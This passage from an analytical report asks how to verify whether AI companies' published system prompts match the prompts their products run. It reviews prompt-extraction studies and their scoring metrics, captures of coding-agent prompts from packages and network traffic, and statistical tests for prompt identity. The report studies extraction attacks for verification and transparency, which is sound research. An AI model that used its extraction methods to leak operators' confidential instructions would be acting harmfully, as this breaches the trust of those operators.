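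The percentage is doubtful because the comparison may be between the prompts of two different products, and because the source of Pliny's text is uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny got the text from Claude Code, which Anthropic's page has never covered. However, the text may not be Claude Code's, because it includes instructions for booking restaurants by phone and renewing prescriptions, which seem meant for a general assistant. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls it simply "the system prompt".

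About 428,000 of the characters belong to 44 manuals for particular skills. The zep-us team found that Claude's skills were stored as files, which the model may open only when it needs them. Without the manuals, the extracted text has roughly 526,000 characters, and the published version is 6 per cent as long. Most of the difference between the two remains, largely because of the definitions of 128 tools.

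The omissions are better described as a limit of scope than as a mismatch. Nobody seems to have found a sentence in the published core that contradicts the live prompt, and Willison and the zep-us team both compared extracted copies with Anthropic's version and found them close. xAI's repository was different. In July 2025 it had a file for the reply bot but lacked instructions that were active in that bot.

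Publishing only some of the instructions can still mislead readers if the company doesn't explain the limit. Until November 2026, Anthropic had not officially said that whole sets of instructions were missing. Some of the missing instructions covered areas where Anthropic's interests and its users' may differ, such as what Claude remembers about users' finances.

The new introduction is more candid, but it makes the published prompt harder to test. If a tester extracts the prompt from a chat with web search on and finds a sentence that differs from the official text, the chat may have used another version. The same is true with search off, because Anthropic promises a match only in "some" of those chats, so no single extraction can now contradict the page.

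The wording also complicates Fable 5.1's account of a fixed core followed by added blocks, since Anthropic describes different versions of the core. Those versions probably had a lot in common in September 2026. Johnson's copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt contained search instructions but still had the sentence about "genuinely" exactly as published. Anthropic could make its claim testable without releasing anything else by stating which settings and models use the published version. Testers could then choose those settings, and any difference would have to be an error in their copy or on Anthropic's page.

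## Experiments that score extracted prompts against known ones

Researchers measure the accuracy of extraction by giving a model a system prompt whose text they already have, extracting it through the chat as an outsider would, and scoring the copy against the original. Any difference must be an error in the copy, whereas a difference between the published and extracted prompts for Grok or Claude could also be an omission by the company.

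### Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's measurements

When Bing Chat's rules leaked in 2023, nobody outside Microsoft had the true text to compare them with. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, addressed this problem by testing extraction on 853 known prompts and 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama 2. The prompts were machine-written instructions, messages that users had sent to ChatGPT, and descriptions of roles such as a food critic. They were short; the user messages, for instance, had at most 256 tokens, or about 1,000 characters.

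The researchers scored each copy in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the known prompt to appear word for word in the copy. An approximate match uses a measure called ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest shared series}}{\text{length of the known prompt}}$$

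A copy with a recall of at least 90 per cent counts as an approximate match. GPT-4 gave approximate matches for 86.0 per cent of the prompts but exact matches for only 63.3 per cent. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 87.5 and 46.7 per cent. So roughly a quarter of GPT-4's approximate matches, and nearly half of GPT-3.5's, had at least one missing or reworded sentence. Some of these differences were trivial, since a changed capital letter is enough to prevent an exact match.

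Neither measure penalizes additions, so a copy that contains the whole prompt plus one invented instruction gets a perfect score on both. That is reasonable for studying leaks, where the goal is to measure how much of the prompt got out. But an invented instruction may be the most damaging error when checking a published prompt, because it looks like something the company withheld.

### Estimating whether a copy is true

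Zhang and his coauthors also tested whether someone without the true text could recognise an accurate copy. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions of known prompts. Given one copy and other copies of the same prompt, the model predicts what share of the true prompt's tokens the first copy contains. They averaged this prediction over different orderings of the other copies and chose the copy with the highest average as their guess.

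When the estimate was at least 90 per cent, more than 90 per cent of guesses were successful extractions for every model in the main comparison except Alpaca-7B. For that small early model, the figure was 80 per cent.

This is better than judging by eye whether two copies agree. The small model learned from known cases how well agreement predicts accuracy, so its confidence has a measured error rate. But that rate applies to short prompts and to models that weren't told to keep them secret. It may not hold for Claude's prompt, which is more than a hundred times longer. The model also predicts the share of tokens recovered, so its estimate can be high even when a sentence is missing.

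### Claude 3 Sonnet and its public prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tried extracting prompts from products whose prompts they didn't know. For one of these, Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with a version dated 4 March 2024 that Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted on X. The extracted copies were not verbatim, so the researchers ignored small differences in wording.

The copies closely resembled Askell's text, but all of them lacked its three sentences about helping with views that many people hold, avoiding stereotypes, and handling controversial topics. They also had a sentence, missing from the public text, telling Claude that it couldn't open links or videos. The researchers thought the extraction was plausibly correct and that Anthropic had edited the prompt in the meantime, because separately obtained copies agreed.

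The copy printed in the paper supports its conclusion. It gives the date as Wednesday 13 March 2024, nine days after the public version. That date did fall on a Wednesday, which a model reciting memorised text would not have known. Claude might have skipped the three missing sentences every time because they were next to each other, but it would also have had to invent the same sentence about links every time. A single edit to the prompt explains both the missing sentences and the added one.

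Anthropic's online archive can't be used to confirm this, because its oldest entries date from July 2024. If Askell's text had been undated, a tester could easily have accused Anthropic of publishing rules on fairness that it didn't use.

### RepeatLeakage's test of authenticity

In *RepeatLeakage*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier work relied on developers to confirm leaked prompts, which developers have little reason to do. They looked instead for evidence in how models work. If a model repeats text by relying only on the text in front of it, not on what it learned in training, then a repeated prompt should be genuine.

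The researchers tested this on three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-small and Qwen2-7B. Each model received sentences such as "The capital of France is" and had to either complete or repeat them. They then added random noise to the model's internal representation of one noun, such as "capital", and measured the probability of the right answer. On one set of sentences, Llama-3's probability of completing the sentence correctly fell from 0.92 to 0.40, while its probability of repeating it correctly fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. Restoring the noun's clean representation at one layer at a time raised the probability of correct completion to 0.63 on average, but that of correct repetition only to 0.72. They concluded that repetition doesn't draw on stored knowledge.

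The experiment can't support a conclusion about whole prompts because it measured only the first token of each answer, and the researchers never added noise to that token. A model that began its answer with "The" counted as repeating "The capital of France is", whether or not it would then have written "capital" correctly.

The argument also has a weakness that a better experiment would not fix. A model can rely entirely on its prompt and still shorten it, as Grok apparently did in April 2025 when it condensed its prompt into notes. A tester who sees only the output can't tell whether the model is repeating the prompt or composing its own text.

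When the sentences were questions, Qwen2's probability of starting the repetition correctly was only 0.53. Peng and colleagues think it was inclined to answer the question instead of repeating it. System prompts consist largely of instructions, so a model may likewise follow a passage instead of copying it. Grok's copy with the completed salad recipe looks like an example.

Peng and colleagues also scored extractions of 90 known prompts, and these results are more useful. Between 69 and 78 per cent of the copies were nearly complete after a single attempt, depending on the model. They scored the copies with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the token closest in meaning in the other and runs up to 100 per cent. They treated 99 to 100 as nearly identical, 98 to 99 as missing one or two sentences, 90 to 98 as missing one or two paragraphs, and anything lower as a failure.

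On this scale, a complete copy scores one point higher than a copy missing two sentences. The bands also can't mean the same thing for every prompt, because the known prompts ranged from a few dozen words to several thousand, and losing one sentence changes a short text far more than a long one.

### Reversed instructions with high scores

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly such measures can fail. The known instruction tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One altered version tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things. Another keeps the original meaning but uses different words and a structured format.

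| Version | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to refuse | 96.72 | 84.00 |
| Same meaning, new wording and format | 86.53 | 27.27 |

In the bands that Peng and colleagues used, the reversed instruction would count as a copy with a paragraph or two missing, and the faithful one would count as a failure. The reversed version would also pass the 90 per cent test that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito devised. Their test uses recall alone, and the reversed text keeps every word of the original except "should", in the same order, so its recall is about 95 per cent. (The 84 in the table is lower because that version of ROUGE-L also penalises extra words.)

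*PSM* (2025), a study of how to protect prompts, still used the 90 per cent test, alongside a second check in which another model judges whether the copy preserves the original's meaning. That check should catch a reversal of meaning, but it gives only a single yes or no for the whole prompt.

Word-overlap scores can rate a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful restatement, because people usually reverse an instruction by adding or changing a word or two but change nearly every word to restate it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Reversals averaged about 0.715, and faithful restatements about 0.062. Embedding similarity has the same weakness. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the words "very well" to a long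 sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

Extraction is unlikely to reverse an instruction, but a tester could easily find a reversed instruction when comparing published and live prompts. If a company published "Discuss elections when asked" and the live prompt contained "Do not discuss elections when asked", a high similarity score would hide the contradiction.

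### Longer prompts

Early experiments used short prompts, which made extraction look easier than it is for commercial products. Li and colleagues took 150 prompts of five kinds from public collections, ranging from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and installed them in GPT-4o. A standard extraction method became less accurate as the prompts became longer and more complex.

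Researchers also counted how many of a prompt's important terms, such as the names of tools and rules, appeared in each extracted copy. The most successful method recovered 31 per cent of them on average, although the same copies had an average BERTScore of 83. Copies that seem fairly close to the originals by BERTScore can therefore lack most of the terms that determine what a product does.

Counting terms can also give too high a score to a copy that adds instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the known prompt describes a bot that checks stock in a warehouse, predicts demand and reorders products. The extracted copy has all the important terms, so it scores 100. But it also tells the bot to consider eight things that the original doesn't mention, including supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance. If the bot's operator had published the real prompt, someone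 with this copy might have wrongly concluded that the operator was hiding an instruction on regulatory compliance.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) usefully gives separate figures for exact copies, copies of the whole prompt with other text added, overlapping phrases, and similarity of meaning. But its known prompts come from the same list of role descriptions that the 2023 experiments used, so its figures are weak evidence about extraction from a large commercial chatbot.

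### JustAsk's consistency score

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026, revised in June) covered far more models in *Just Ask*. In January 2026 they used their program, JustAsk, to try to extract the system prompts of 41 models. Of these, 12 were available only as a service, 23 were open models that anyone could download, and 6 were versions that other developers had trained further.

The researchers had no official prompt for almost any of these models, so they scored agreement. JustAsk obtained two copies in the same way and another in a different way, then compared their embeddings:

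$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{sim}(a_1, a_2) + \text{sim}(a_1, b)}{2}$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are copies from the same approach, $b$ is a copy from a different approach, and sim is cosine similarity. An extraction counted as successful if its consistency was at least 0.7. All 41 models passed, hence the paper's claim of "100% extraction success".

The result depends heavily on the 0.7 threshold. The lowest score was 0.715, for a ByteDance model that operates graphical interfaces. Only 37 models would have passed at a threshold of 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85. The researchers say they chose 0.7 by examining the scores of successful and failed attempts, but they don't explain how they knew which attempts had succeeded when they had no true text to compare against.

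The full table gives scores for all 41 models, both for agreement between copies from the same approach and for agreement between different approaches. According to its caption, the researchers recorded the first score for only 2 models and the second for only 32. The simplest explanation is that the caption is outdated, but readers can't be sure which scores the researchers measured.

### What "100% success" includes

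Zheng and colleagues also graded the extracted texts, and the grades are much less impressive than the headline result. Of the texts from 41 models, they rated 1 (2 per cent) as verbatim, 12 (29 per cent) as strong paraphrases with specific rules, and 28 (68 per cent) as weak paraphrases with a basic identity and generic guidelines.

So two thirds of the successes consist of statements that almost any chatbot would make. The paper's worked example has this problem. In one copy, the model comes from Company Y, is helpful, harmless and honest, and declines harmful requests. In another, Company Y developed the model, which emphasises helpfulness, safety and truthfulness and refuses to help with illegal activities. The two copies have a similarity of 0.891, and the researchers count this as a successful extraction "with high confidence". But a model with no system prompt could have written both,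 because companies train chatbots to describe themselves this way.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, including five that said they came from OpenAI. An operator has little reason to write a prompt that credits a competitor, so these claims almost certainly didn't come from a live prompt. The researchers attribute them to training data that contained the output of other companies' models. This explanation is sensible, but it means the models were drawing on their training when they described themselves, and their descriptions still counted as extracted prompts.

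Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, claimed to come from StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on how JustAsk questioned it. A production prompt is unlikely to name three different developers, yet Step3 passed the consistency check with a score of 0.770. Its other statements about itself were presumably similar enough each time to outweigh the contradiction.

The researchers acknowledge the central problem in their list of limitations, which is that where no official prompt exists, "the consistency score measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that their checks confirm the method captures genuine prompts and not fabrications.

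One of those checks is whether the extracted texts follow a structure that OpenAI researchers described in 2024, in which a system prompt takes priority over the user. According to the paper, 91 per cent of the texts state this priority explicitly. But the full table marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41 models, so the 91 per cent must rest on a looser definition or be a mistake. Following the structure would be weak evidence anyway, since models can learn from public research what a system prompt usually looks like.

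### Whether there was a prompt to find

JustAsk accessed all 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Developers normally supply the system prompt when they use this interface. Companies use the prompts they write for their own chatbots on other interfaces.

Some companies add text to API requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 and xAI with Grok, so a few of the 41 models probably had a short operator prompt. An open model's prompt would have to come from the company hosting it, and a host that only sells access has little reason to give a model a personality or a list of things to refuse.

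Many of the extractions were therefore probably descriptions of how companies had trained their models, which would explain why two thirds of the texts were generic and why some named the wrong developer. Zheng and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the extracted prompts refer to avoiding harm and 91 per cent to being helpful, and present this as evidence of what companies write in system prompts. If there was often no system prompt, these figures instead reflect how chatbots describe themselves.

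Claude Opus 4.5 may have answered correctly in JustAsk's first attempt, when it described its identity and principles but denied having a document it could quote. The researchers recorded this as a partial result, continued, and eventually counted the model as a success with a consistency of 0.874. In the same month, the zep-us team extracted about 170,000 characters from the same model on claude.ai, where Anthropic does use a long system prompt. Both teams could have been right about the surface they tested.

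Testing the API with no system prompt would help to settle this. The researchers could run an open model on their own computers with an empty system prompt and ask the model to reveal it anyway. If the answers reached a consistency above 0.7, a score at that level would not show whether a prompt exists.

### Scores where the text was known

Zheng and colleagues wrote system prompts for four of the leading models and measured how closely the copies JustAsk extracted matched them. When the models weren't told to keep the prompt secret, the average similarity was 0.719. The table lists these scores beside the consistency that the same or closely related models had reached through OpenRouter when the researchers didn't know the prompt.

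| Model | Consistency, prompt unknown | Similarity to a known prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.828 (Codex version) | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |

Each model's extracted prompts matched one another more closely than they matched the known text. Excluding Grok, the models' ranking by consistency is the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Claude, for example, is second of the four in consistency and last in accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two columns come from different experiments, but the results show that high consistency in one setting doesn't predict an accurate copy in another.

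This seems to conflict with the best evidence for the consistency score. In the controlled experiments, consistency and true similarity had a correlation of 0.94, which the researchers take to mean that consistent extractions are reliably accurate. The correlation describes how the two scores moved during multi-turn conversations. Both would tend to rise as a conversation goes on and the model reveals more, which can produce a strong correlation even if consistency is a poor guide to which final extractions are accurate. The paper doesn't report how many measurements the correlation is based on. The correlation also doesn't show how the consistency score behaves on a model without a prompt, since every model in the controlled experiments had one.

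Zheng and colleagues built the known prompts from the identity and guidelines that JustAsk had extracted from the same models earlier. If Gemini describes itself in much the same way whatever its prompt contains, its answers would score well against a prompt made from that description even if it copied none of the prompt. The true accuracy may therefore be lower than 0.719.

An instruction not to share the prompt reduced the average score to 0.676, and a longer one that described common ways of extracting prompts reduced it to 0.587. Claude's score rose slightly with the short instruction, from 0.600 to 0.616, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. In a separate test, three runs of the same plain agent on Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

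Some of the paper's other scores count only the best of several attempts. On a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, the best of JustAsk's three copies scored between 0.727 and 0.812 on four models. Someone checking a real product can't pick the best copy this way, because that requires the true text.

The comparison that comes closest to checking a published prompt is for Grok 4.1 Fast, whose extracted text had a similarity of 0.89 to xAI's official prompt on GitHub. The researchers rated only Grok's text as verbatim. It reproduced a policy block with its tags, the principle of "maximal truthfulness", and information about xAI's subscriptions.

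This is good evidence that the two texts had a lot in common, but it doesn't show that xAI had published what the model was receiving. The paper doesn't identify which of xAI's files it used. The subscription information resembles the chat assistant's file, but JustAsk used the API. xAI may have sent similar text in both the chat assistant and the API, or Grok may have learned the wording in training, since the repository had been public for six months when xAI released the model. Grok's answer also included material that sounds more like publicity than instructions, such as the supercomputer xAI trained it on and the fictional characters that inspired it.

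The paper also tests JustAsk on two real coding tools with public source code. Its copies reached 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI, which is below the level that counts as success on the consistency score. The paper also gives similarities to the true prompt for three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI, but doesn't explain where the true text came from. Zheng and colleagues describe some of their released files as "extracted ground-truth files", so the reference texts may themselves be extractions.

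### Checking for a single sentence

A score of 0.89 can support the claim that a published prompt and a live one cover broadly the same subjects. A much lower score would be evidence that a company had published something entirely different. But the 2025 accusations against xAI concerned single sentences, and no score in these experiments could have shown whether the live prompt contained such a sentence.

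Suppose a model copies its prompt very well, and drops or changes only one sentence in a hundred. A prompt of 30,000 characters has about 300 sentences of 100 characters each, so the copy would have three errors on average. If the errors are independent, the probability that it has none is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

One difference between this copy and the published text is therefore not unusual, even if the company published the full prompt.

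Repeating the extraction helps more with single sentences than with whole-prompt scores. If errors are random, the probability that two copies both lose or change a particular sentence is one in 10,000, and the probability that this happens to at least one of 300 sentences is about 3 per cent. A difference that appears in both copies therefore needs another explanation, such as an edit by the company, a display fault or a habit of the model. For example, three sentences were missing from every copy of Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt.

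The exact wording of a sentence can be stronger evidence than any of these scores. Johnson's copy of Claude's prompt contains the same grammatical slip as Anthropic's text. That is far stronger evidence about that one instruction than a similarity of 0.89 is about any instruction in Grok's prompt.

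## Coding agents whose prompts can be read on the user's own machine

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and xAI's Grok Build use a language model to read, write and run code on a developer's computer. A tester can often read their prompts without querying the model.

On a chat website, the browser sends only the user's message, and the company's server adds the system prompt. With a coding agent, the program installed on the user's machine does much of this work. It assembles the prompt, adds descriptions of its tools and details of the machine, and sends everything to the server where the model runs. The user can therefore read the prompt both in the downloaded package and in the request as it leaves the computer.

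Users can read a system prompt without installing anything if the software assembles it in their browser. Anthropic launched Claude Design as a web product on 17 April 2026. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas describes saving his browser's network traffic and finding the full 30,240-character system prompt in it, along with 55 tools.

### Reading the package and recording the traffic

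Mason (2026) obtained three coding agents' prompts in different ways for *Arbiter*, a study of contradictions in such prompts. Codex CLI's was a plain text file of about 22,000 characters in the public source code. Claude Code's came from its package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and had about 78,000 characters including the tool definitions. Gemini CLI had no prompt file because its code builds the prompt section by section at run time, using feature flags (switches in the software) to decide which sections to include. Mason wrote a program that assembled the prompt with every flag on and got about 27,000 characters, though possibly no user has ever received exactly that text.

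Claude Code's package contains many prompts. Piebald, which makes software for developers, runs a script on each Claude Code release and publishes the results. By June 2026, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* listed more than 500 strings and tracked changes over 216 versions. Some strings describe tools, some are prompts for subagents (helpers with their own instructions), and some are for small jobs such as giving a session a title.

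Piebald says the strings are "guaranteed to be exactly what Claude Code uses", because they come from the program's own code. The wording does match, but a particular session may not include every string, since the program includes many of them only under certain conditions. The list also has three entries for a code review command that show zero tokens, although their descriptions mention several steps. The program presumably builds those instructions from other strings.

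Recorded traffic shows which strings the program sends. *I was 40+ years old when Claude hacked itself* (2025) reproduces logged requests from Claude Code, one of which went to Haiku, Anthropic's small model, with its own system prompt for checking whether a shell command had a second command hidden inside it. Piebald's list has an 823-token prompt for the same purpose. The main model does not need that prompt for its own work, so a tester who asked it for its instructions would probably not learn about the check. The same goes for a two-part, 16,651-token prompt in the same list, which has Claude act as a security monitor and decide whether to block an agent's actions.

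Mason also recorded 49 Claude Code sessions between 3 and 7 March 2026. Within a version, the prompt changed only in its environment section, which holds the working directory, the date and the state of the user's code. This is good evidence that a prompt captured in one session is representative of other sessions of that version, though five days is a short period.

Between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71, tool definitions fell from 35 to 13 per cent of the prompt because Anthropic had moved many of them to a separate field of the request. Someone who compared only the prompt field would have mistaken what was mostly a move for a large cut.

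### Claude Code's prompt in September and December 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compared its instructions with those of the previous version. The system prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, with 7 lines added and 26 removed. The tool descriptions shrank from 869 lines to 851 and made up more than four fifths of the instructions in both versions.

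Many of the edits softened a rule without changing its subject. The instruction that Claude "MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" became a statement that a concise answer is "generally less than 4 lines". A paraphrase such as "keep answers under four lines" would fit both, so an extraction that only paraphrased the prompt could not have shown which version was running.

The comparison also shows why a diff should include the tool descriptions. The system prompt lost the line "NEVER commit changes unless explicitly asked", which told Claude not to save work to a project's history unasked. Nearly the same line appears in a new set of safety rules for Git. Those rules are ten lines long, more than the system prompt gained in total, so at least some of them must be in the tool descriptions. A diff of the system prompt alone could have suggested that Anthropic had dropped the rule.

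*Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces a full capture of the prompt from 9 December 2025, roughly 14,000 characters long without the tool descriptions. The text has backslashes before its quotation marks and a numeric code in place of a dash, which is how software encodes text in a request. This is good evidence that the text came from the traffic and not from a model's retelling.

The captured prompt contains oddities that a paraphrase would probably have removed. A paragraph on security appears twice, one bullet in a list is empty, and the prompt tells Claude first that its output will appear on a command line and later that it is running inside VS Code, a graphical code editor. These oddities make sense if the program assembles the prompt from pieces. As *How Claude Code builds a system prompt* (2026) explains, the program uses many conditional statements to choose what to include, and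 a captured prompt shows the result but not the conditions.

The copy isn't exact either. It has placeholders for the working directory, the operating system, the date and the list of tools that Claude may use without approval. Claude needs the real values, so whoever posted the text probably removed them. Any Claude Code user can record a request to see what fills these placeholders, whereas readers could not see what filled xAI's `dynamic_prompt`.

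Outsiders could already read the pieces of Claude Code's prompt in the package, but the code that chose between them was much harder to follow until Anthropic accidentally made it readable. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with a file that let anyone recover more than 512,000 lines of readable source from the compressed code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release.

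### What asking for the prompt kept and lost

Zheng and colleagues also tried JustAsk, their extraction program, on Claude Code in January 2026. They could check one result, the prompt for Explore, against the package. Explore is a subagent that searches a project's files and must not change them. JustAsk's copy of its prompt had an embedding similarity of 0.94 to the text in Piebald's collection.

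The copy kept the substance, since both texts forbid creating, modifying or deleting files and restrict the tools in the same way. Anthropic's documentation also describes Explore as read-only, with the tools for writing and editing files denied. The wording differed, and the score doesn't measure how much that matters, because two texts can score above 0.94 even when one negates a sentence in the other.

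Another extracted text, JustAsk's copy of the prompt for the subagent that runs commands, shows the kind of thing that gets lost. The paper quotes part of it, including four rules about Git. The table lists these rules beside the Git rules that Claude Code 2.0 received in September.

| Subject | Text in Claude Code 2.0 | JustAsk's copy, as the paper quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | NEVER update the git config | never update config |
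| Destructive commands | NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands unless explicitly requested | never run destructive commands without explicit request |
| Hooks (automatic checks) | NEVER skip hooks (--no-verify, --no-gpg-sign, etc) | never skip hooks |
| Overwriting shared work | NEVER run force push to main/master | never force push to main/master |

The copy has all four prohibitions and the exception for explicit requests, but it omits the names of the options that skip hooks. It also omits the word "git" from the first two rules, which makes both broader. "Never update config" would stop an agent from editing any configuration file, an ordinary part of programming. The comparison is imperfect because the texts are about four months apart and may come from different parts of the product, and the researchers may have shortened their quotation. But if Anthropic had published the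 left-hand column, a tester with the right-hand one could have accused it of hiding a ban on editing configuration files.

The extraction of the main prompt seems to have lost much more. The paper's introduction gives 6,973 tokens as the length of Claude Code's own instructions, but this is the sum of five prompts in a later table. The main agent's prompt is only 1,707 tokens, or about 7,000 characters, and the December capture is about twice as long. Anthropic may have shortened the prompt in between, but the model more likely condensed it. JustAsk nevertheless gave this copy a consistency score of 0.95, the highest of the five, so a model can apparently leave out the same half of its prompt every time.

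### Gemini CLI and Codex CLI

Zheng and colleagues compared JustAsk's copies of the prompts with the tools' public source code, and JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI. Every method they compared scored lower on Codex CLI (0.310 to 0.671) than on Gemini CLI (0.573 to 0.919), so the difference isn't specific to JustAsk.

Both prompts were public, so either model could have seen its own in training. That might have raised both scores, but it can't easily explain the gap between them. The two prompts are also similar in length.

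One possible explanation is that the researchers compared the Codex copy with the wrong file. Willison (2026) posted the base instructions that Codex uses with GPT-5.5, and the Codex prompt that Mason studied named GPT-5.2, so OpenAI seems to write each prompt for a particular model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents and was written with substantial help from Claude, found that the limit on answer length in OpenCode's prompt also depends on the model. The paper on JustAsk doesn't identify the Codex file or model it used. But the Gemini CLI extraction scored well, even though its reference text should have been harder to get right, since someone has to assemble it with the correct flags.

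The models' reluctance may also contribute to the gap. The Codex version of GPT-5.2 revealed its instructions only after eleven turns of conversation, and a model that reveals them only indirectly is more likely to describe them than to copy them, which would lower its score. But both it and Gemini 3 Pro were among the eight of JustAsk's 41 models that resisted simple requests and needed a longer conversation. GPT-5.2 also copied more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro in the experiments with known prompts, though a model may repeat a text based on its own self-description more readily than a product's working instructions. The cause of the gap remains uncertain.

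Recording one request from each tool would have removed the doubt about the reference text. A score of 0.671 is no evidence that OpenAI's public file differs from the prompt that Codex sends, because the extraction is the least reliable part of the comparison. Someone checking the publication could instead diff the file against a recorded request, which would show any difference exactly.

### What the server can still change

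Even an exact reading of the program doesn't show what the company does on its own servers. In July 2026, a security researcher known as Cereblab recorded the traffic of Grok Build version 0.2.93 and found that it was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, even with the "Improve the model" setting turned off. When Cereblab repeated the tests a few hours after publishing the finding, the uploads had stopped, although xAI had not released a new version. xAI's server had begun sending the program two settings, `disable_codebase_upload: true` and `trace_upload_enabled: false`.

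xAI then published the source code. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, it runs to about 844,530 lines and still contains remnants of the upload function, now disabled. Readers can check what the published program is able to do. But version 0.2.93 was the same program before and after the switch, and its code alone could not have told a reader which way xAI had set it that day.

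The setting controlled uploads, but the same mechanism would work on a prompt. Gemini CLI and Claude Code both include some prompt sections only under certain conditions. A company could have its server decide whether one of those conditions is met, which would let it turn an instruction on for only some users or for one afternoon. Whether a tester would notice depends on where the instruction is added.

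| How the instruction reaches the model | Visible in the package | Visible in recorded requests |
|---|---|---|
| The program always sends it | Yes | Yes |
| The program contains it, and the server switches it on | The text, but not whether it is on | Yes, for that user at that time |
| The server sends the text to the program, which passes it on | No | Yes |
| The server adds it after the request arrives | No | No |

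The last row is a real possibility, because OpenAI's API added the date and other hidden text to GPT-5's input in August 2025. There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google adds hidden text to requests from its coding agent, but inspecting the package or recording what the program sends could not rule it out. The Decoder reports that Grok Build can now run entirely on the user's machine. Testing it that way would rule out changes made by xAI's server, but would not cover the service that most customers use.

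To find text added on the server, testers still have to question the model, but they have an exact copy of everything the program sent, which they don't have with a chat website. If the model reports an instruction that isn't in that copy, either the server added it or the model made it up, so the tester only has to investigate that instruction rather than a whole prompt.

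## Tests and proofs that do not rely on the model's own account

A tester can also check a published prompt without asking the model about its instructions, for example by running the same model with that prompt and comparing its answers with the live product's. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova et al., 2025) presents a statistical test of this kind, designed for developers who suspect that a competitor has copied a confidential prompt. Like those developers, someone checking a published prompt has its full text and wants to know whether a service runs on it.

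### Comparing two sets of answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out the test step by step. The tester chooses *n* questions and sends each one *k* times to the live service, then does the same with a reference, which is the same model running on the candidate prompt. Software turns every answer into an embedding. The tester averages the embeddings from the service, averages those from the reference, and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages:

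$$s_{\text{obs}} = \cos(\mu_{\text{service}}, \mu_{\text{reference}})$$

This similarity will be below 1 even if the prompts are identical, because a model words its answers differently each time. To find out how low it can fall by chance, the software pools the 2*k* answers to each question, deals them at random into two new groups of *k*, and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times. If the prompts are the same, it shouldn't matter which group an answer came from, so the real similarity should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one:

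$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } s^* \le s_{\text{obs}}}{\text{number of shuffles}}$$

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, p is 0.012. When p is below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05, the tester concludes that the prompts differ. Otherwise, the result is "Insufficient evidence". The test can therefore show that a service isn't running on the published prompt, but it can't confirm a match. A tester who asks too few questions will get "Insufficient evidence" for almost any prompt.

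Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological steering. They wrote pairs of prompts, one neutral and one biased, and asked five general questions about the subject. The biased religious prompts added a line telling the model, for example, that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. The biased political prompts told the model that it believed a conspiracy theory and should let this influence its answers without mentioning it. For comparison, some pairs used the same prompt twice.

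| Experiment | Model | Changed prompts detected | False alarms on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious bias | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious bias | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious bias | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
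| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2 per cent) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons (2.6 per cent). These are good results, but most of the prompts were only a sentence or two long, so the added line made up a large part of each. Only the last row uses a long commercial prompt. For it, Kröger and Barkett took Grok 4's prompt from GitHub and wrote one altered version with a conservative Christian worldview, so the 50 comparisons all test the same broad change. They could not use the altered prompt from Grok's real incident because xAI never published it.

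### How small a difference the test can find

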